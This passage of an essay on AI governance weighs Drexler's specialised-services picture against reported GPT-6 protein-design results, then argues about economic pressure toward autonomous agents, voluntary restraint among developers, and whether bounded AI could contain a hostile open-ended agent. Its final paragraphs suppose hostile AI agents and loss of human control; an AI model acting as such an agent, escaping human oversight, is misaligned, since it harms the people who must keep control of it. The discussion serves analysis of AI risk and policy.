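Protein design is a useful test of Drexler's picture, because researchers have long relied on specialised models for it. In August 2025, OpenAI was using a small version of GPT-4o specialised for protein engineering. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general models could design proteins using reasoning and code.

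凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) gives the laboratory results, which OpenAI obtained with the protein company Onava:

| Task | Designs tested | Designs that bound to their target |
|---|---|---|
| New small proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 (10.9%) |
| New binding loops for six nanobodies (small antibodies) | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| New versions of fragments from five therapeutic antibodies | 272 | 179 (66%) |

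In the first task, GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and selected which candidates to test. Even with that help, the success rate was below the 19% originally reported for RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. The figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough.

But the general models are catching up. On MotifBench, a computer test of designing proteins around a required structure, 43.7% of designs by OpenAI's latest internal model met the standard, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. No laboratory has yet confirmed the internal model's advantage.

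These results count against one version of Drexler's proposal, in which many specialised services remain better than any general system. If one model can do most of the steps, a drug company has less reason to maintain a separate service for each. The company can still give a general model one bounded job at a time, with people deciding what comes next. GPT-6.2 could write and run code, which gave it some freedom in how it worked, but its job was to produce designs for given targets, and people made and tested the proteins.

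Companies will also be tempted to automate those decisions. Somebody has to choose which part of a target to bind, how strictly to filter the candidates and which designs to order, and a model that can design the protein may soon make these choices well too. Once it can, the work will no longer require people to make these choices, and they will stay in charge of them only if a policy requires it.

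### Necessity or choice

AI systems can be highly capable at many valuable tasks, including translation, protein design and mathematical proof, without open-ended aims or wide access to the world. Other tasks mainly require a system to act on its own. A company that wants software to run its warehouses all night, or to repel a cyberattack on its network within seconds, would lose most of what it is paying for if it removed the software's autonomy. It can still limit that autonomy to those warehouses or that network.

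Nobody has shown that open-ended agency is a technical requirement for high capability. The pull towards it is mostly economic and political, which doesn't make it weak. Aguirre thinks that peacefully stopping a race between companies would take government intervention, and that stopping one between countries would take unprecedented cooperation. Voluntary restraint becomes less reliable as more developers are able to build dangerous agents. If 20 developers each had a 95% chance of refraining and decided independently, the chance that all 20 would refrain is

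0.95^20 ≈ 36%

How much a single exception matters depends on Barak and Edelman's second hypothesis. If people equipped with bounded systems can contain a hostile agent, the exception might cause serious harm without ending human control. If they can't, every developer able to build such an agent would have to refrain for as long as the danger lasted. Someone who calls loss of control inevitable must therefore also argue that governments and companies will fail to prevent dangerous open-ended agents, and that bounded AI will be too weak to contain them.
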